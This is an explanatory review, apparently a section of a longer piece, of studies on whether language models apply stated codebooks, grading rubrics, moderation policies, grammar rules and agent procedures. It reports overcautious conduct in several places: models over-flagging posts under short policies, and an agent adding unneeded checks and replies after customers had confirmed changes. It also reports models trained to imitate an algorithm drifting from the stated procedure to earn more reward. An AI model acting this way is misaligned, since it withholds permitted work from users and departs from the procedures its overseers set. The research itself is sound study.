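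*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies a codebook with finer distinctions. The correct label is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose among 15 such labels. Their average F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases.

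That is a large improvement, but 21.2% of the labels changed when He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had introduced this kind of test on the reasoning that a model that understands a codebook should give the same labels whatever the order of its entries. This sensitivity to order is separate from the influence of learned word meanings, and is another reason why a stated definition may fail to control a label.

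He and colleagues also swapped the label names and did change the answer key to match. Scores were low, but they acknowledge that the instructions and some definitions still used the old names. The prompt therefore gave contradictory directions to any model that tried to follow it.

### Grading rubrics on newer models

The codebook audits used older open models. Some of the newest models appear in tests of *rubrics*, the written criteria that a model uses to grade another model's answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale of a rubric, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria alone. They then converted each reversed score back:

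converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

A judge that follows the reversed rubric should give the same score, after conversion, as it gave with the normal one. Models don't always repeat their own scores, though, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal rubric twice. Their measure is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between the normal and reversed runs. The first three columns of figures below are for summaries graded from 1 to 5, and the last is for chatbot answers graded from 1 to 10.

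| Judge | Agreement, normal rubric twice | Agreement after reversal | Loss (points) | Loss on 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 76% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 | 27 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that none of their seven judges is fully immune, and 30 of 35 losses across all judges and benchmarks exceeded their threshold of 2 points. Even so, the stronger judges do follow a reversed scale to some extent. No number on a scale from 1 to 10 converts to itself, so a judge that kept giving its usual numbers would never agree with its normal scores after conversion. GPT-5.4 agreed with them 59% of the time, compared with 74% when it simply repeated the task, so it must have used the reversed meanings in most cases. GPT-4's result with swapped labels was very different, but a reversed scale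 is simpler to apply than exchanged definitions, and the two tests have no model in common.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. When they reversed the criterion in medical grading rubrics, the judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and it had trouble even with unaltered rubrics. Given one answer written to satisfy a criterion and another written to violate it, it gave the expected opposite verdicts only 37.7% of the time. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether learned standards override a rubric.

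*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) finds that rubrics strongly influence model judges. Small judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. However, nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and comparing an exam answer with an official one is much easier than applying an unfamiliar definition.

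*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that models asked to revise a rubric moved it towards their own standard. A grader could then follow the revised rubric faithfully and still not apply the standard that the people who wrote the original wanted. Letting a model explain a term in its own words carries a similar risk. In Wu and Xiao's tests, such explanations failed as a substitute for source definitions.

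### Moderation policies on newer models

Content moderation is closer to the toxicity task that Casanova and colleagues used. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 decide which Bluesky posts broke the social network's rules. When given only the labels and short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

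Detailed definitions therefore still help current models, mainly by stopping them from being too strict. The result doesn't prove that the models applied each rule, since a long and careful policy might make a model more cautious in general. Even with the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of only 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. The reviewers judged that only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so a few different decisions would change these scores noticeably.

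Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content under a fixed set of categories. It scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. This is one of the clearer signs in moderation that training a model on one set of definitions can make it harder to steer with another.

In *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same comments under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for esports chat banned only certain types, such as insults about gender. GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow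 them.

That may well be true, but precision would fall somewhat anyway. Suppose a model catches every violation and wrongly flags 20% of permitted comments. If 1,000 of 2,000 comments break the rules, it makes 200 false flags and its precision is 83%. If a more permissive policy leaves only 400 violations, it makes 320 false flags and its precision is 56%, even though it still flags 20% of permitted comments. The share of permitted insults that each model flagged would be a better measure. The answer key is also a problem because a committee of three language models wrote most of it, and people intervened only where all three disagreed. If those models also reacted to offensive words, the key may contain the same errors that the test is meant to find.

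### When the human label is in doubt

Human labels can be wrong too, as some of the contract answer keys were. People disagree about what is rude or hateful, and they may not apply the official definition consistently. If the labels for 50 of 1,000 texts did not follow the definition, they could account for more than a quarter of the 180 errors that the average model made in the Casanova study.

This could also help explain why high-confidence errors were so hard to correct. Some of them may be texts that the model labelled correctly but that were mislabelled in the dataset, in which case no definition should have changed the answer. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in toxicity labels, and the models again corrected well under half of their errors. That makes this bias an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary disagreement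 or careless labelling. A more direct check would be to have several people relabel the errors that persisted, using the official definition.

The Bluesky study shows how much such a check can matter. The researchers considered only 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be unsafe, along with 34.6% of similar posts that Bluesky had left alone. Using the platform's own decisions as the answer key would have led to quite different conclusions about the models. The reviewers agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but they needed a third person to settle some cases.

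Some disagreements between models come from the supplied policy. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Both models were using the policy, so any error was in how they weighed the definition against the exceptions.

Disputed labels are a much weaker explanation for the swap results. They lower a model's score with both the correct and the swapped definitions, so they can't explain why models kept the original label much more often than they followed the new definition.

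When a rule is open to two readings, models seem to favour the common one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automated legal grading, describes a Thai bar exam on which three examiners disagreed about a point the grading regulation didn't settle. Of 26 models acting as judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. The models broke no stated rule, and the study doesn't show whether they would have followed the minority reading if the rubric had required it.

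## Grammar rules that models can explain

People disagree far more about what counts as toxic than about whether a verb agrees with its subject, so wrong answers about grammar are easier to interpret. Linguists test knowledge of grammar with *minimal pairs*, pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and in which only one sentence is acceptable. "The dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" are a minimal pair for agreement. A model that guesses will pick the right sentence half the time.

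Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, give an example in which reading for meaning leads to the wrong choice:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The first sentence is acceptable and the second is not, because "ever" needs a word such as "not" or "only" that applies to the part of the sentence containing "ever". In the first sentence, "only" applies to the whole statement about freezing. In the second, "only" is inside the clause about who admires the popsicle, so it doesn't apply to the part containing "ever".

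Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the second sentence after reasoning step by step. It first paraphrased both sentences, turning the second into "A popsicle freezes only if Danielle, and no one else, admires it". This paraphrase dropped "ever" and moved "only", which removed the error. Sonnet then labeled both sentences grammatical and picked the second as clearer.

### Putting the explanation in the prompt

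Scheinberg and colleagues call their remedy *grammar prompting*. A strong model (Sonnet or OpenAI's o1) explains the relevant rule to a beginner in about 250 words, without example sentences. The explanation then goes into the prompt with the pair of sentences to be judged. Given this explanation, Sonnet identified the position of "only" and chose the right popsicle sentence.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for three small models (GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and a Llama model) and two large ones (GPT-4o and Sonnet).

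| Language and models | No help | Step by step | Explanation | Explanation and step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, small | 66.0 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| English, large | 78.9 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese, small | 77.4 | 77.1 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| Chinese, large | 90.2 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| Russian, small | 81.5 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Russian, large | 95.0 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

Reasoning without the explanation did little for the small models. With both reasoning and the explanation, their average lag behind the large models shrank from 13.0 points to 5.8. The explanation alone didn't always narrow the gap, which grew in English from 12.9 points to 17.4 because the large models gained more. The gains would be smaller on grammar as a whole, since Scheinberg and colleagues mostly picked kinds of sentences that GPT-4o had done poorly on.

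The largest change was in Chinese, where a question that offers alternatives with the word *haishi* can't also end in the question particle *ma*. GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence 18.7% of the time, and 16.7% when it reasoned step by step. Scores far below 50% mean it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. With Sonnet's explanation in the prompt, it scored 100%.

### Rules that still fail

Some rules were much harder to apply. English "island" rules limit which parts of a sentence can move to the front to form a question. "Many boys will embarrass what patient?" is acceptable as a surprised question, but "What will many boys embarrass patient?" is not. GPT-4o scored 77.2% on these rules without help and at most 82.1% with an explanation. Even a model that knows such a rule must divide the sentence into the right parts before it can apply it.

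Chinese classifiers are the words that stand between a number and a noun. An explanation can give the rule that the classifier must suit the noun, but the model must already have learned which classifier each noun takes. Haiku's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 68.6% with Sonnet's explanation and to 63.7% with o1's. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most or all of the loss. Explanations also helped little with Russian argument structure, which covers the nouns a verb can take and their forms. Haiku did worse with every version of the explanation, and neither large model gained more than two points.

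A model can seem unable to apply a rule when the explanation it was given is poor. On English ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the listener can fill in, Sonnet scored 81.0% without help. Its score fell to 62.0% with its own explanation and step-by-step reasoning, but rose to 98.0% with o1's explanation.

### What the explanation contributes

These gains don't all show that a model knew a rule but failed to use it. The small models received explanations from stronger models, so they may have learned the rule from the prompt. Sonnet is a better test because it was also given its own explanations, which raised its English accuracy from 79.8% to 90.3%. But the request for those explanations named the rule and showed labelled pairs, neither of which Sonnet had when it first judged the sentences.

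Scheinberg and colleagues ran two controls. When they gave GPT-4o an explanation of an unrelated rule, it averaged 75.8% in English, slightly below its 78.0% with no help, so extra text about grammar wasn't enough. They then gave it a "textbook" of all the English explanations, and it scored 77.8%, compared with about 90% when it had only the relevant one.

The textbook contained every rule GPT-4o needed, but it barely helped. Much of the benefit of grammar prompting must therefore come from someone choosing the right rule for the model. That choice is easy in a test that groups sentences by type, but a user with an unfamiliar sentence may not know which rule it breaks.

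### Rules compared with examples

Scheinberg and colleagues also tried three labelled pairs in place of an explanation. In English, Sonnet scored 97.3% with the pairs and GPT-4o 94.5%. They compare these scores with 90.2% and 87.9% for grammar prompting, which makes the examples look much better. They label those lower figures as results with o1's explanations, but the figures match their results for Sonnet's explanations. With o1's explanations and step-by-step reasoning, the two models reached 95.2% and 92.7%, so the examples were about two points ahead. The small models did considerably better with explanations than with the pairs.

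Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules*, found a clearer advantage for examples on a harder task, dependency parsing, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "the dog chases the cat", "dog" depends on "chases" as its subject. They had GPT-4o parse eight languages, including Bambara, Yoruba and Cantonese. In one version, GPT-4o first wrote rules, such as "a verb can have a noun as its subject", from five parsed sentences, then received those rules in a second prompt. Another version instead listed relations in which each word had appeared in the training data.

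Both kinds of help clearly improved parsing when the prompt had no examples. The benefit was smaller with three examples and gone with five. To check whether the word lists helped, Ginn and Palmer repeatedly resampled the test sentences and compared results with and without the lists. Their confidence that the lists helped was 98.0% with no examples, 61.3% with three and 43.9% with five, where 50% would mean no sign of a difference.

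This doesn't mean that GPT-4o stopped following the rules once it had examples. It had written the rules from five similar sentences, so they could add little to five examples. The rules also had faults. In one Bambara sentence the main verb was "ye", but the examples had used "ye" only as an auxiliary. GPT-4o put it in a separate category and then failed to recognise it as the main verb. In another sentence, the rules correctly allowed a particle to attach to either a pronoun or a noun, but they didn't mention word order, and GPT-4o attached the particle to the wrong word without breaking any of the rules.

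Human guidelines helped less than GPT-4o's own rules, even though they should have avoided these faults, since annotators use them to produce the correct parses. Ginn and Palmer suggest that the model may have failed to apply the guidelines, or that the guidelines require knowledge of the language that the model lacked. A prompt with both the guidelines and word-by-word translations would help to tell these explanations apart.

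### Asking for Tulu and getting Kannada

More than two million people in southern India speak Tulu, but very little Tulu text is online. Models asked for Tulu tend to drift into Kannada, a related neighbouring language that is much better represented, so rules stated in the prompt have to compete with a strong prior. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), Devadiga and Chopra tried to prevent this drift by adding material to the prompt in stages.

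Each cell below gives grammatical accuracy, then the share of replies that contained a Kannada word from a list of 50, both as percentages.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for Tulu | 25 / 75 | 20 / 80 | 15 / 82 |
| Grammar rules added | 63 / 28 | 62 / 32 | 58 / 35 |
| Word bans added | 72 / 10 | 70 / 12 | 65 / 15 |
| Examples and a self-check added | 85 / 5 | 82 / 7 | 78 / 6 |

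The grammar rules corrected the grammar and also cut the use of Kannada words by nearly 50 points, probably because the grammar section included Tulu pronouns and verb forms. The prompt also banned certain Kannada words and gave a Tulu replacement for each, such as *yān* for *naanu* ("I"). The model could still produce the banned words, because the bans were only text in the prompt.

The order of the stages affects these comparisons, so Devadiga and Chopra also removed one part at a time from the full prompt. Removing the grammar rules lowered accuracy by 25 points in Gemini, 24 in GPT-4o and 8 in Llama, but raised the use of listed Kannada words by only 4 to 8 points. Removing the bans raised the use of those words by 13 to 16 points and lowered accuracy by 7 to 10. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by only two or three points, so examples didn't make rules redundant here, although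 they did in parsing.

The vocabulary measure can overstate how well the bans work, because it counts only the 50 words that the prompt prohibits. A reply could avoid all of them and still be full of other Kannada words. But ratings by three native speakers, who didn't know which prompt had produced each reply, suggest that the improvement was real. Their average score for vocabulary rose from 1.7 to 4.4 out of 5. Fluency reached only 3.6, and many replies sounded translated.

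### Deliberately false grammar

An altered rule is a better test than a correct one, as with the swapped program symbols. Devadiga and Chopra gave Gemini false rules that swapped two case markers, reversed gender agreement and changed verb endings. Accuracy fell from 85% to 38%. Changing the rules would have made no difference if Gemini had ignored the grammar section.

The false rules also seem to have been worse than no rules, since Gemini scored 38% with them and 60% when the full prompt had no grammar section. That comparison is less secure, because an appendix lists 25% for a version labelled "no grammar", with no explanation of how it differs, and the false rules would be an improvement on that score.

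It is also unclear whether Gemini applied the false rules as written or became confused because they conflicted with the examples in the prompt. The share of replies with listed Kannada words rose from 5% to 32%, which looks more like confusion, since none of the false rules called for Kannada. The accuracy score can't distinguish the two because the automatic checker looks for correct Tulu and marks both kinds of error wrong. Counting how often Gemini used the swapped markers would settle the question.

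### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for invented languages and gave them to models without examples of the required output. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, OLMo-2 and an untuned Llama 3, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qj" and "vx", and asked for a story in a language built from them. In GPT-4o's typical story, 57% of letter pairs came from the list. When the prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in English, the figure was 0.2%. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the instruction and not just repeating unusual text.

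Another rule required a second, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". The models mostly chose verbs very close in meaning to the first one. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning and 0 means unrelated, the typical pair scored 0.90. With a revised prompt stating that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated to the first, the score dropped to 0.20. The models could avoid pairing related words, but the word "irrelevant" alone hadn't been enough to make them do it. GPT-4o's 50 stories contained 1,085 usable verb pairs under the first prompt but only 594 under the second, possibly because of the clearer wording.

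Many of the wrong answers followed part of the rule. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which has an unrelated second verb but puts the ending on the wrong verb. Llama added "-qw" to nouns as well as verbs, and Qwen produced "togetherqw". GPT-4o often repeated the same mistake throughout a story, as if it were following a slightly wrong version of the rule. All-or-nothing scoring, as in the program tests, would not show that these answers were partly right.

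The hardest language used digits for words. To translate "Her mother's cat was happy", a model had to combine these parts:

| English | Code | How the rules build it |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4) |
| mother's | 756 | father (7), female (5), possessive (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was happy | 95! | be (9), past (5), good feeling (!) |

The answer is 354075608095!-, with a 0 for each space and a dash at the end. The digit 5 means "female" in two places and "past" in the third, and neither meaning is related to the number five.

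Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer by how many short runs of characters it shared with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen had a median score of 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without that reasoning, it scored no higher than GPT-4o's 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen's weights were the same in both conditions, so a lack of the necessary ability can't explain its low score without reasoning.

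### Knowledge that models do not express when asked

Models can also be better at following a grammar rule than at explaining it. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Chen and Jumelet tested models on about 121,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. First they counted whichever sentence in a pair the model gave the higher probability as its choice. Then they asked the model which sentence was grammatical. The table gives the accuracy of the largest instruction-tuned model they tested in each family.

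| Model | From probabilities (%) | When asked (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

When asked, Llama did only a little better than guessing, although it gave the right sentence the higher probability nearly four times in five. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the *inarticulate gap*. Llama had a similar gap before instruction tuning, so the tuning didn't create it. Within the Gemma 3 family, the gap in the seven languages with the most online text fell from 22.8 points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. In languages with very little text, even the probabilities were often close to chance, so the models had less knowledge to leave unexpressed.

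Gemma 4's gap is negative because tuning lowered its score from probabilities more than its score when asked. The first fell by more than nine points from 85.6%, and the second fell by two points from 84.4%. For example, the tuned model gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the correct version with "remain". Part of the drop in the probability score may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet placed the sentences inside the tuned model's chat markers, where isolated sentences are unusual.

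These results also bear on grammar prompting. Scheinberg and colleagues tested models only by prompting them for answers. When models answered incorrectly without being given an explanation, their probabilities may have sometimes favored the correct answer. The two studies can't show how often this happened. Chen and Jumelet tested only agreement, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning, although it might have helped the models' answers match their probabilities.

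A hint much smaller than a grammar rule can bring out some of this knowledge. Chen and Jumelet put a short statement before each sentence, in the same language, saying which language it was in. The tuned models' average accuracy, measured from probabilities, rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, with the largest gains in languages that have little online text. An English version of the statement raised it to 80.1%, so most of the average gain seems to come from naming the language.

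## Agents that read the rules correctly and choose the wrong action

A model acting as an agent may explain a rule correctly but still choose the wrong action when it has to apply the rule, often many times in a row. Researchers had already seen models describe a sound strategy for a game and then play differently. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this knowing-doing gap appears when the model works out the strategy itself.

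### A calculation that did not decide the choice

In their bandit games, a player presses one of several buttons at each of 50 steps, and each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average. A *greedy* player keeps pressing the button that looks best so far and may never find a better one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids this by giving every button a value:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

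Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The square-root term is a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about a button. An untried button has an infinite value, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

Take an invented game with three buttons, after ten presses.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
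| Red | 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

UCB presses green. If the reward is only 0.10, green's value becomes 0.10 + √(2 ln 11 / 1), or 2.29. Red's value is 1.79, so UCB presses green again.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the values and act on them. Over 64 games, or 3,200 decisions, 87% of the model's calculations were correct. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. When its calculation was correct, the model pressed the button with the highest value only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.) In one reply, the model wrote that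 the untried buttons had infinite values, then pressed green again because its value was "high enough to warrant another try".

Every greedy error must have happened while at least one button was still untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, so pressing it is scored as correct. A model that never presses one button can repeat the same error for most of a game, so the 3,200 decisions amount to far fewer independent tests.

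The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to models that write a correct algorithm but can't carry it out, and recommends running the algorithm in an external interpreter. Gemma, by contrast, carried out the algorithm well enough but didn't act on the result.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on bandit games. Training made the reasoning and actions that earned more reward more likely, and both models came closer to the reward of an ideal player. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward during training for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50% to 70%.

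They describe this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is that the models explored more and earned more. They don't report how often a trained model computed the right button and then pressed another. With a much simpler change, in which the software made Gemma 2 27B try every button at the start, the model nearly matched UCB without any training.

A model can earn more reward while following an algorithm less closely. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploring less. This is useful if the goal is reward, but not if a developer needs the model to follow the stated procedure.

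*PaperGuide* (2026) reuses the bandit test with three options. Qwen2.5-7B acted on 41.6% of its correct calculations, and a model of the same size trained to read scientific papers acted on 50.3%. Their calculations were correct at only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, respectively, whereas guessing would pick the best option a third of the time. The comparison therefore covers a small and possibly unusual set of decisions.

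### Separating misreading from a bad decision

In the bandit test, the model calculates and chooses in the same reply. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman instead asked separately which action to take and what the facts of each situation were, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is carrying or whether a policy permits an action. The model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others.

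The test has 19,663 such situations, or *states*, mostly from simulated households, simple games and customer service. Each state includes a goal, the history so far, any rules that apply and the possible next actions. Fourteen of the 18 systems are "System One" models, which assign a probability to each listed option in a single pass and write no text. Three are ordinary language models with reasoning turned off. Only GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model, reasons before it answers, so the results mostly describe choices made without written reasoning.

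Each state has one of four outcomes, depending on whether all the factual answers are right and whether the action is right. The table gives the percentage of states with each outcome for a weaker fast system (Kev-9B), the most accurate fast system (Gemma-4-31B) and GPT-6.1.

| Factual answers | Action | Kev-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 41.6 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
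| All right | Wrong | 18.4 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| At least one wrong | Right | 21.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 19.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| *Share of wrong actions with all facts right* | | *49* | *81* | *85* |

When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they still answered all the factual questions correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the system. GPT-6.1 had both the highest accuracy (88.4%) and the highest share of wrong actions with fully correct answers (85%).

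From Kev-9B to GPT-6.1, wrong actions with all facts right fell from 18.4% of states to 9.9%, and wrong actions with a misread fact fell from 19.0% to 1.7%. Both kinds of error became rarer, but misreading fell much faster, so wrong actions with all facts right make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

Reading can still matter when a high share of wrong actions come with correct factual answers. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly on 94.3% of states. It chose wrongly on 10.5% of those states, compared with 29.9% of the states it misread. If its wrong actions were unrelated to misreading, about 94% of them would have come with correct factual answers, but 85% did.

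### Wrong actions that may be right

Some of the actions counted as wrong were as good as the expected ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman worked out the consequences of each of these actions in the three simulators. When GPT-6.1 had all the facts right but chose an action counted as wrong, that action was also optimal in 34% of cases in the household simulator, 64% in a grid game and 96% in a cooking game. The 85% figure therefore includes many choices that an ideal planner could have made.

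In customer service, GPT-6.1 was the least accurate of the six strongest systems, at 70.9%, mainly because it was more cautious. When the correct action in the answer key was a tool call, often to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 instead wrote back to the customer 16.7% of the time and looked something up again 5.3% of the time. These two responses account for 80% of its errors in such cases. The answer key comes from conversations that ended successfully, so an unnecessary check counts as a wrong action. Whether such a check is actually a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong change would do.

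All 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems got every fact right but chose the wrong action on the same 141 states. By chance alone, we would expect no states like this. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on only 40% of the 141. These states may be difficult, but the same pattern would appear if the answer keys were wrong or if the right action depended on a fact that no question covered.

### When the facts are enough to determine the action

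A model can correctly answer every factual question it is asked and still lack the fact it needs to choose the right action. Suppose an agent has to fetch a mug. It is in the kitchen, its hands are empty and its last action succeeded. In one case it has seen the mug in a cabinet, and in another it has seen the mug in a drawer. Questions about only its location, its hands and its last action have the same correct answers in both cases, but the correct actions differ.

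Li, Krishnan and Padman state a condition that rules this out. Let *S* be a set of states that share the same goal, rules and correct factual answers, and let *G(s)* be the set of acceptable actions in state *s*. The facts are sufficient if at least one action is acceptable in every state in *S*:

⋂ *G(s)* ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in *S*

A group of states may have no acceptable action in common even when every pair of them does. This happens, for example, when the acceptable actions in three states are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}.

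The main benchmark doesn't guarantee this condition, so they generated 1,200 new states that meet it. Each state has four rules in order, a default action and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds. The history establishes eight yes-or-no facts, sometimes changing one later. Four of these facts decide which rule applies, and each of the other four is a distractor that makes an action outside the procedure look plausible.

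An invented refund policy shows the ways an agent can choose the wrong action. The rules are: if the parcel was stolen, open an investigation; if the item arrived damaged, refund it; if the return period has passed, refuse; if the customer is a member, offer credit; otherwise, request a return. The parcel wasn't stolen, the item arrived damaged, the return period has passed and the customer isn't a member. The customer has also asked for a manager, which the policy doesn't mention. The correct action is a refund. The last column gives the number of errors made by JEV, a commercial System One model.

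| Error | Wrong action in the example | JEV's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong precedence: a later rule whose condition also holds | Refuse | 125 |
| Distracting fact: an action outside the procedure | Call a manager | 103 |
| Default action, although a rule applies | Request a return | 23 |
| A rule whose condition is false | Open an investigation | 0 |

JEV chose correctly on 79.1% of these states. When it received the values of the eight facts instead of the history, it chose correctly every time. It could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Adding the correct values of the four relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97.4%, while adding the four distractors lowered it to 75.1%.

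OpenAI Decisions, a fast model, applied a rule with a false condition in 149 of its 250 errors. In at least 131 of those, it had answered all four relevant factual questions correctly, so it chose the rule even though its own answers showed that the rule did not apply. For Clef, a model from Cloudflare, removing only the distracting facts raised accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%. Gemma-4-31B scored 99.1% from the history, so not all fast systems have this problem.

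A learned prior may contribute to some of these errors, since a distractor makes a familiar response look appropriate. But the rules use words in their usual senses, and an agent can make a precedence error simply by losing track of the order. As with the long programs in the earlier tests, failing to apply a rule is not by itself evidence that an old meaning has overridden it.

### Code that applies the rules to the model's answers

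If a model reads the facts correctly but combines them badly, a program can combine them instead. The model answers each narrow factual question separately, and ordinary code checks the rules in order and returns the action for the first one that applies. Li, Krishnan and Padman compared this with adding the model's factual answers to the prompt and letting it choose again. The table gives the percentage of correct actions on the generated states.

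| System | From the history | With its own answers added | Code applied to its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Clef-27B | 59.3 | 74.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4 | 76.7 | 96.5 |

Clef's factual answers were fully correct on 1,197 of the 1,200 states, yet it chose the wrong action about a quarter of the time even when it was given those answers. Clef therefore needed code to apply the rules, in addition to having the facts in one place.

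This repair depends on having explicit rules and the right questions. On 2,783 states from the original benchmark, adding a system's own factual answers to the prompt raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 points in most cases. For four strong fast systems, adding the answers corrected 25% to 34% of the errors the systems made despite getting all the facts right. It also turned 2% to 4% of correct actions into wrong ones, which offset much of the gain because correct actions were about five times as common as these errors.

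Open-ended tasks also require a plan. On 644 household states, giving JEV the correct facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised it by 16.3 points. When asked for the sub-goal, JEV gave the right one in only 66.8% of states. Extra facts could also lower accuracy. In states where the agent had seen one object it needed but not another, giving Gemma a list of the places it hadn't searched lowered its accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%, because it went searching instead of fetching the object it had already seen.

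### Changed records and changed rules

Two other tests in the same benchmark give very different results. In customer-service tasks, Li, Krishnan and Padman edited one field in a customer's record so that the same policy required a different tool call. Four strong fast systems answered every factual question about the edited states correctly, but after a relevant edit they changed the call in only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen3.8-27B) of cases. Eikos-27B did best, at 72%, and never changed its call after an irrelevant edit. These percentages come from only 83 matched sets of states, but even the lowest percentage is unlikely to be due to chance.

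The edit changed one field, so the rest of the conversation may still have supported the original call. To choose correctly, a model had to identify the new value, apply the policy to it and give it more weight than the rest of the conversation. The factual questions tested only part of this process.

The other test comes closer to pitting a stated rule against prior knowledge. It used a cooking game whose description included a notice that the usual rules of cooking had changed, so ordinary knowledge about recipes was wrong. JEV, Gemma, Clef and Qwen3.8-27B chose the action required by the new rules in 90% to 99% of states. The result held in a second set of games generated later. So a rule that contradicts common knowledge is not always hard for a fast model to follow.

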